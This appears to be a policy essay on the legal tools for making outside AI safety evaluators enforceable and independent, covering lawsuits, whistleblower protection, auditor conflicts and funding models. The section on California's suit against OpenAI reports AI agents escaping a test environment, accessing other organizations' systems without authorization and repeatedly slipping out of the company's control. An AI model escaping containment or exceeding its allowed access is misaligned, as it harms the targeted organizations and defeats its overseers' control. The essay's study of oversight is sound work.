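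European law sets a similar limit. Private certification bodies decide whether many medical devices can go on sale in the EU, but they apply detailed legislation under government supervision. Since *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), EU institutions have not been able to delegate broad discretion to private bodies. The Commission could therefore rely heavily on an expert's findings about a model, but would have to decide for itself whether to order a recall.

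A public official needs to decide what the safety standard is, whether to fine a developer, and whether to stop a particular release on a contested judgment about risk. The official must have real power to disagree with the evaluator, including access to the evidence and enough staff to understand it. An agency that approved every objection from the evaluator without reading it would invite the complaint that the evaluator was really in charge.

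A temporary hold is the hardest case. Suppose a statute bars a developer from releasing a model for 14 days after a licensed evaluator files a written objection. A court might see this as the legislature's own waiting period, which the evaluator merely triggers, or as a two-week private veto. The statute would be safer if it listed the grounds for an objection, let an official end the hold at any time, and made the hold expire unless the official or a judge extended it. It would be safer still if the official imposed the hold, within a day of receiving the objection. The developer could then challenge a government decision, with the evaluator as a witness rather than the defendant.

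## Enforcing a company's promises when no statute backs the monitor

A company that advertises an outside monitor can face a lawsuit if the monitor is weaker than advertised, even though the monitor may have no right to sue. False statements have consequences under consumer protection law, securities law and the company's contracts with its customers. These laws and contracts rarely force a company to obey its monitor, but a judge who finds deception has wide discretion over what to order the company to do.

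| Route | Who sues | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC only | A statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An end to the practice, and penalties if the company later breaks the order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, or anyone who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | An injunction and the return of money; also penalties if a public prosecutor sues |
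| Public nuisance | A public authority, or a person with a special injury | A substantial and unreasonable harm to many people | An order to stop the harm or pay to remove it |
| Securities law | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A materially false statement and, in most cases, intent or recklessness; investors must also show a loss | Damages for investors; penalties and injunctions for the SEC |
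| Customer's contract | The customer | Breach of a term about the monitor | Damages or a refund; the customer may also be able to leave |
| Insurance policy | The insurer | A materially false answer in the application | Cancellation of the policy from the start |
| Federal contract, under the False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on its behalf | A knowingly false claim for payment, on a point that mattered to the government | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |

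### When a broken promise is deceptive

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2014, after reports that Uber employees were looking up customers' trips, the company said it closely monitored employees' access to customer data. The FTC challenged that claim in 2017, alleging that Uber had stopped using its automated monitoring system less than a year after introducing it. Uber settled and agreed to outside assessments of its privacy program every two years for 20 years.

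The agency has less power to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not win refunds for consumers through its main power to seek injunctions. A company's first deceptive statement therefore often leads only to an order about its future conduct. The FTC has opened a broad investigation of AI companies, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

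Under California's law, the attorney general only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. The best precedent for an AI developer's promises may be *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In press releases and letters, Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories, partly by citing a favorable outside review it had commissioned. Marc Kasky, a California activist, alleged that the statements were false. Nike answered that the First Amendment protected them as part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court rejected that defense four to three, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. Nike settled in 2003 and put $1.5 million into a group that monitors factories.

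A developer's statement that outside evaluators test every model before release would be a similar factual claim, and a court could check whether it was true. Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" would be harder to challenge. It was about future conduct, OpenAI later published the narrower terms, and few people are likely to have bought a ChatGPT subscription because of it. Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development is even less like advertising, and a court would probably treat most of it as protected political speech.

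California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also applies directly to such statements. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises an evaluator access in its framework is therefore legally required to provide it, though the developer can later remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

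### What California alleges against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed his unfair competition and public nuisance claims in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

In the unfair competition claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI was breaking its own internal policies when it assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped a test environment. The claim also covers the agents' unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

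OpenAI has made some of this easier to prove. After the attack, it admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But poor monitoring is not deceptive by itself, so the state will have to compare specific public statements with what OpenAI was doing when it made them.

OpenAI is alleged to have lost control of its agents more than 80 times. International Business Times UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

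OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The point about other labs is a poor answer to the deception claim, because a false statement is still false if competitors have the same problem. It helps more against the nuisance claim, where a court has to decide whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably.

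### The dispute over subpoenas

The state says OpenAI still has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, weeks after receiving a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

The state can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Now that it has sued, it can also use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery will probably produce much more than the subpoena did, but OpenAI can object to individual requests, and the process may take many months.

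Discovery can also reach the evaluators. A confidentiality agreement limits what METR or Transluce may publish, but it doesn't excuse them from answering a valid subpoena. The attorney general could therefore obtain even Transluce's unpublished results on internal-only models, though a judge could keep trade secrets under seal. An evaluator's contract should expressly allow disclosures the law requires, and the evaluator should keep notes it would be comfortable defending in court.

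### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so it could also reach a developer that had never said anything about safety. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value.

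Its best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017). A California appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, although they knew it was dangerous. The court required them to pay for removing the paint from older houses, and told the trial judge to hold a hearing on appointing a receiver, a person who manages money or property for a court, to run the cleanup fund.

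The lead paint was still on the walls when the case went to trial, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI can argue that the nuisance is over and that California is trying to regulate a future risk. The state answers that the incidents kept happening. Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending nuisance law. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because it thought the legislature should handle the problem.

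### What the court could order

California seeks injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its operating company.

The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000 for the two defendants together. But courts can count deceptive statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A similar count for a product as widely used as ChatGPT could lead to a very large penalty.

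The most detailed press account of the relief sought, from International Business Times UK, mentions no outside monitor. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes a demand for monitoring systems and secure testing environments, but those systems would monitor OpenAI's agents rather than the company itself.

The judge could appoint a monitor anyway. Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition, "including the appointment of a receiver". A receiver can take over a company's property, which is much more drastic than inspecting its test records, so the section should also cover a monitor. Under California's procedural code, a court in a contested case can also grant any relief that fits the case made in the complaint, even if the plaintiff did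 not ask for it.

Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which is much shorter, lets an authorized public body or officer abate (end or remove) a public nuisance and leaves the details to the court. An abatement order could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments and prove to an outside expert that the isolation works. Either section could support an order to stop a particular kind of testing until the company fixes a defined problem, but would not justify giving an evaluator the final decision on releases.

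The state can also get an early order more easily than an evaluator suing on a contract could. When a statute provides for an injunction and a public authority shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave harm. It could also argue that its new safeguards make an injunction unnecessary, because injunctions are meant to prevent future violations.

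Courts can move quickly on a narrow request. In April 2026, a woman alleged that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and asked the same San Francisco court to keep him locked out. Within about a week of her filing suit, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). An order to pause one named test could be nearly as simple.

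### Lawsuits that ask for an outside veto

Florida has asked for much more than California appears to want. On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier filed a motion to stop OpenAI from developing any AI models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The order would last while his lawsuit continues and would give an outsider power over development as well as releases.

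As reported, the request doesn't identify the third party or the standard for approval, so a judge who granted it would be delegating a decision without saying how to make it. It is also doubtful that the order would have force outside Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Florida's consumer protection law provides for injunctions effective throughout the state, but OpenAI develops its models mainly in California. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

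Uthmeier relies heavily on warnings from OpenAI's leaders, including Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them. These warnings are good evidence that OpenAI knew about the risks. Using them against the company could also lead other executives to say less about risks, which would make an outside monitor's job harder.

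Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued five developers in San Francisco on November 12. They want to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. As private plaintiffs, they first have to show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to the National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the organization had not spent those resources on the lawsuit itself. An evaluator that spent staff time correcting a developer's misleading safety claims could try the same argument.

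In 2023, plaintiffs in a proposed class action asked a federal court to freeze OpenAI's products until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. They dropped the case within a few months.

### Investors who relied on safety claims

Investors have a stronger financial incentive to sue than most evaluators do, but they need to point to a specific false statement. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on general language such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on it. A statement that an independent evaluator had full access to a company's models is specific enough to be proved false.

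The mining company Vale made claims of roughly that kind. Its dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated outside safety audits, obtained fraudulent certificates that its dams were stable, and misled investors about the risk. In 2023, Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million. An AI developer that pressured its evaluator into a favorable report and then cited the report to investors would risk a similar case.

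Anthropic has faced another legal risk since it sold shares to the public in November. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over a materially false statement in the company's registration documents without proving that Anthropic intended to mislead them. But they can recover only their losses, measured from a price no higher than the $83 offering price, so an investor whose shares are worth more than that has essentially nothing to claim.

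A stockholder who sues for damages normally gets money rather than a monitor, but a suit on the company's behalf can also lead to changes in how the company is overseen. Boeing's stockholders accused its directors of failing to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX, and the 2021 settlement brought the company $237.5 million from the directors' insurers. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and set up an ombudsperson program for employees' concerns. A settlement with an AI developer could similarly require its board to meet regularly with an outside evaluator.

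### Conditions from customers, insurers and government buyers

A large customer can make an evaluator's access a condition of its contract with the developer. A hospital chain, for example, could require the developer to notify it within five days if an evaluator leaves or reports a serious restriction on its work. The chain could also reserve the right to cancel. The customer's losses are easier to prove than an evaluator's, and it can threaten to take its business elsewhere without relying on a court. One customer may be too small to matter to a developer, but a few dozen banks that insisted on the same clause would have real influence.

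Insurers check what companies tell them about their precautions. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation within weeks. An insurer could ask an AI developer equally precise questions about its evaluators and refuse cover if the answers were poor.

But insurers can set conditions only for risks they are willing to cover. According to the nonprofits' complaint, as reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told the SEC on November 10 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. So for the worst risks, the developer may have no coverage that an insurer could threaten to withdraw.

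Government buyers have the strongest legal tool, the False Claims Act. It could apply if a federal contract requires an outside evaluator and the developer knowingly bills the government while shutting the evaluator out. An insider can bring the case for the government and keep part of the recovery, so a government contract is one of the few places where an AI company's promise about its monitor could give an employee a direct right to sue. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued under the Act, accusing the company of misrepresenting its compliance with security requirements in federal contracts. Aerojet paid $9 million in 2022 to settle, and Markus received $2.61 million.

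### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Most of these lawsuits depend on an insider who is willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, shortly before or at the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked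 intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In their open letter, the three said she had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. They also said they had coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported.

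OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies that safety concerns had anything to do with the decision and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising them. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge who is right or how serious the violations were. The dismissals could discourage cooperation even if they were justified. Balesni said former colleagues feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). An engineer who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed has good reason to avoid all of them. California separately alleges in its lawsuit that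 OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reported.

### Which disclosures the law protects

American whistleblower laws usually protect employees only if they report to someone on a specified list, which rarely includes private evaluators. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to a public body, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. California's 2026 law on frontier AI adds protection for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if nobody has broken a law, but only to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone suitable inside the company.

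An employee who tells METR about a skipped safety test therefore has less legal protection than one who tells the attorney general. The AI law might protect Korbak's internal warnings. If he sued under it, he would have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons.

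Federal law has a similar gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who discloses the same secret to an evaluator can't rely on that immunity.

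The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It also protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it covers breaches of the AI Act. An evaluator's staff could qualify for protection if they report to a competent authority.

Even a partly unenforceable confidentiality agreement can deter people from speaking. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2025 court filing that the company had required departing employees to sign strict confidentiality agreements to keep equity they had already earned, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public. An SEC rule bars companies from using such agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, and California's AI law has a similar ban for the safety reports it covers.

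The simplest remedy is for the developer to promise, in the evaluator's contract and in its own staff policies, not to punish employees who communicate with the evaluator in good faith. The developer should state which material is off limits and name someone who can answer questions quickly. Employees should also have the right to enforce the promise themselves, because the evaluator may be unwilling to sue over someone else's job.

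### Who can sue the monitor

A court-appointed monitor is generally immune from damages claims, a protection that METR and Apollo Research lack. Federal courts generally give special masters the same immunity as judges when they are doing the work the judge assigned, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Atkinson-Baker v. Kolts* (1993). A company can challenge the monitor's report before the judge but can't sue the monitor for its losses. The immunity does not cover work outside the appointment, which is another reason for an appointing order to describe the task precisely.

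An evaluator working under contract has no such immunity. Investors who relied on a mistaken report might sue it, as might the developer, but California makes it difficult for investors to win. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), people who had lost money on the failed computer maker Osborne sued the accounting firm that had approved its financial statements. The state's supreme court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Others can sue over a negligent misstatement only if the auditor meant to influence them or a specific group they belonged to. An evaluator that publishes for the general public has a good argument that it had no such group in mind, but these limits would not protect it if it lied.

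A monitor has more reason to worry about liability for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher for negligence because it had endorsed the shoes to encourage people to buy them. A report that calls a model "safe" looks like that seal, much more so than a report that lists the tests, the results and the limits on access.

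The FTC can also pursue a monitor for deception. It accused TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000. Evaluators should therefore describe their own work as carefully as they expect developers to describe theirs.

Even a lawsuit that fails can be expensive for a small organization. CNBC reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months by August. California lets defendants ask a judge to dismiss weak claims over speech on public issues early in a case and recover their legal fees. This would help an evaluator more against a defamation suit than against a claim that it broke its contract. Before starting work, an evaluator should ask the developer to cover claims by third parties, except where the evaluator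 acted dishonestly or recklessly, and should buy its own insurance. A legislature could also give evaluators immunity for honest findings. That would make critical reports less risky to publish, but people harmed by a careless evaluation could then sue only the developer.

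## Making a monitor independent and accountable

A veto can be legally valid even if the people it affects have no good reason to accept it. If METR held up a model that a group of hospitals wanted to use, the hospitals could fairly ask who had put METR in charge. They could ask the same about the developer's directors, since nobody elected them either. People who study authority have offered four main reasons to accept someone else's decision, and some of these can apply to a private evaluator's decisions without a statute.

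### Four grounds for a monitor's authority

Consent is the easiest source of authority for a monitor to get. A developer that signs a contract with an evaluator has agreed to the inspection and can't reasonably call it an intrusion. But the developer can't consent for the people who would use the model or those it might harm.

A monitor's authority can also rest on expertise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is justified if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. On this view, a developer that wants to avoid releasing a dangerous model should defer to an evaluator who is better than the developer at spotting one.

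It is unclear whether any evaluator is good enough yet. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much beyond the test itself, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said they are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, acknowledged that the field lacks good ways to oversee many AI agents working together. Developers face the same scientific problem and also have a commercial reason to be optimistic. An evaluator can therefore be worth listening to even if its methods are poor by the standards of older fields.

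Even excellent judgment doesn't give anyone a right to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund put the objection this way in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

An evaluator has more control over the fairness of its procedures than over any other basis for its authority. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts. He found that people's willingness to accept an authority depended more on whether they thought it had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. An evaluator can publish its criteria in advance, hear the company's side, give reasons and correct its mistakes. But Tyler was measuring why people obey, and a polite hearing can also make people more willing to accept a bad decision.

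The last ground is authorization by the public, through a legislature or an official whom voters can eventually replace. A private evaluator without statutory authority doesn't have it. The White House Accord doesn't provide it either, because the companies that signed it still choose their own evaluators.

### Whether competence and openness can justify a veto

The argument for voluntary monitors is that private people already decide whether to release models, and an evaluator's veto adds a second private judgment to the developer's. Nobody has a right to a model that its developer hasn't released. If the developer agreed to the veto and the evaluator is competent and open about its reasons, the arrangement doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

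Germany's steam boiler inspectors are an encouraging precedent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organizations that now inspect German cars and much else. German states later accepted the associations' inspections in place of their own, after the inspectors had shown that they could do the job without any public authority.

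A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* expects legislators to find it easier to require AI evaluations if working evaluators already exist. The commenter was answering the complaint that, until evaluations are required, evaluators mostly help the developers' public relations. Some evaluators have tried to avoid this. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* corrected the impression that METR was formally overseeing the leading developers. METR had only run informal pilots with them, and the mistaken impression made it seem more important than it was.

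The boiler comparison is imperfect because the owners who joined the association insured each other, so they paid for its mistakes. An AI evaluator that wrongly blocks a model mostly harms other people, such as a security team that needed the model to find flaws in its software, and those people can't vote the evaluator out.

Those who think only a public authority can justify a veto also worry about concentrated power. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight. The concern grows as more developers join a voluntary scheme. Customers can buy from another developer if METR blocks one company's model, but if every leading developer gave METR a veto, a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff would in effect decide which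 AI models the world could use, with no duty to hear from anyone affected.

This argument has gaps too. A public mandate doesn't make officials competent, and Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for the technical expertise and speed the work requires. American voters can't authorize anyone on behalf of people in Brazil or India, who will also be affected by the results. And if Congress never acts, waiting for public authority leaves the decision with the developer, who has even less right to make it.

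The public-authority argument is right about an open-ended veto, particularly one that covers several developers, but it is much less convincing against a short delay, for published reasons, after which the developer's board decides. The public loses little from a two-week wait and may learn something from it. A monitor that wants more power than that will probably need an official who can overrule it.

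### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay a monitor comes from factory audits in India. Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, as AI developers will under the Illinois law.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator's help. In a two-year experiment, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the existing one.

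In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants pick them. They paid the auditors from a common pool, with a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Plants had good reason to pollute less because the regulator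 could order them to close or have their water and electricity cut off.

The basic incentive is the same for AI. An evaluator that hopes a developer will hire it again has a reason to go easy on it, even if everyone involved is honest enough never to mention it. But nobody should expect an 80% improvement from copying the scheme:

- An engineer can measure a chimney again the next day. A second evaluator can rerun a test on an AI model, but whether the result makes the model too dangerous to release is partly a matter of opinion.
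- Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could do the same job. A lottery among METR, Apollo Research and Transluce might give one of them a subject it knows little about.
- The plants couldn't leave the system, whereas a developer that volunteers for one can usually quit.
- The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and repeat measurements together, so their results don't show how much each of these contributed.

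Repeat measurements and pooled payment look like the easiest parts to copy. Random assignment would be worth adding once there are enough qualified evaluators.

### Who should appoint and pay

In a workable version for AI, developers would pay into a fund by a fixed formula, such as a share of their computing spending. Trustees whom no developer can appoint or dismiss would choose the evaluators. American listed companies already pay a compulsory fee, based on their size, to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit them. A voluntary fund would need several years' money in advance, so that a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by withholding its next payment.

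The developer still needs some say over who enters its offices. Every member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds for rejecting someone, but a good agreement would make them the only grounds and require the developer to give its reasons to the trustees in writing. Otherwise, the developer could quietly reject the most critical candidates.

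METR avoids the payment problem because it is funded by donations. It also turns down money from AI companies' employees and, AFP reported, from their executives. These rules are stricter than what the Illinois law requires of auditors. They are also expensive because, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has pointed out, it has to compete for staff with the developers it studies.

METR still faces questions about its independence, even though it refuses money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has criticized its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. Some ties are unavoidable because the field is small and people in it often know each other. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it can't remove. It should also publish roughly what its free access to each company's models is worth, because a developer could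 pressure METR by threatening to withdraw that access.

### Business ties, shares and job offers

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter setting three minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator to be "meaningfully independent". The table applies these conditions to three evaluators, using what is publicly known.

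| Condition | METR | Accenture | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI company owns or governs it | Meets the condition | Appears to meet it | Appears to meet it, though OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| No other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies | Appears to meet it, apart from free model access | Fails | Doubtful, because its work for OpenAI resembles a contractor's |
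| No payment or reward that depends on its findings | Meets the condition at Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't pay it | No such payment announced | Not stated |

Accenture is not independent of Anthropic because the two already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The partnership included plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture earns fees by helping other companies adopt Claude, so a damning safety report could hurt its own sales.

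Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, could survive a falling-out with Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could. But it would still have a conflict of interest, and Anthropic would be unwise to rely on Accenture alone to reassure anyone. Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work, could help by disclosing what Accenture earns from Claude and keeping its evaluators' pay and promotion separate from those sales.

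The letter's condition on payment offers limited protection because it permits a flat fee from the developer, and an evaluator that wants its contract renewed knows that a critical report could lose it the next fee. The Gujarat auditors were in the same position. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work.

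The letter doesn't cover what an evaluator should do when a developer it assesses might buy it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to reporting from The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but owners who might one day sell to OpenAI still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. An evaluator should disclose any acquisition talks with a developer it assesses and pause the assessment while they continue.

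Individual evaluators can have conflicts too. Many qualified people used to work for a developer, and some still hold its shares, often because they can't sell them yet, as Koivula and Tlaie note. The simplest rule is that they sell the shares or stay off assessments of that company. Anthropic's stock market listing should make its shares easier to sell once any restrictions on early sales end.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI includes them in its protocols for assessors. But California voids most agreements that limit whom people can work for, as its supreme court confirmed in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). If METR's employment contract banned staff from joining Anthropic for a year, a California court probably wouldn't enforce the ban.

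The Sarbanes-Oxley Act deals with the same problem by restricting the audit firm, which generally can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. Copying that rule exactly would be a mistake, because a developer could then get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring its team leader. It would be safer to let the evaluator stay and have another organization recheck the departing person's recent work.

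### Removal, reply and publication

A monitor won't stay independent for long if the developer it monitors can fire it. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the main obstacles for auditors. The trustees of a common fund could hold the power to remove a monitor and use it only for stated causes, such as a serious leak or an undisclosed conflict of interest. They should hear from the monitor first and publish their reason for removing it.

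The developer deserves a chance to answer before a report comes out, since evaluators make mistakes and a false alarm can do harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. The easiest way to do this is for the developer to comment in writing and for the monitor to publish the comments with the report.

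METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 didn't quite do this. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR deserves credit for disclosing the arrangement, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security hole that an attacker could use. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives them 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. There is much less reason to hold back a finding that a developer skipped a test or ignored a warning. A 90-day wait would also make a warning about an imminent release useless, so assessors should be free to publish their overall conclusion immediately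 and withhold only the dangerous details.

Readers also need some way to judge redactions without seeing the redacted text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, so METR could check whether the redactions hid anything that mattered to Anthropic's argument. Every evaluator should ask for both drafts.

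New evaluators may find it harder to publish freely. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from firms it hasn't worked with before, while those firms learn how its models operate (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). A trial period is understandable, but a new firm can't build a reputation for candor if the company it is assessing approves everything it publishes. The trustees could approve those early reports instead.

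### Levels of assurance

A report based on six weeks of limited access supports much weaker conclusions than one based on a year of unrestricted access to a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart.

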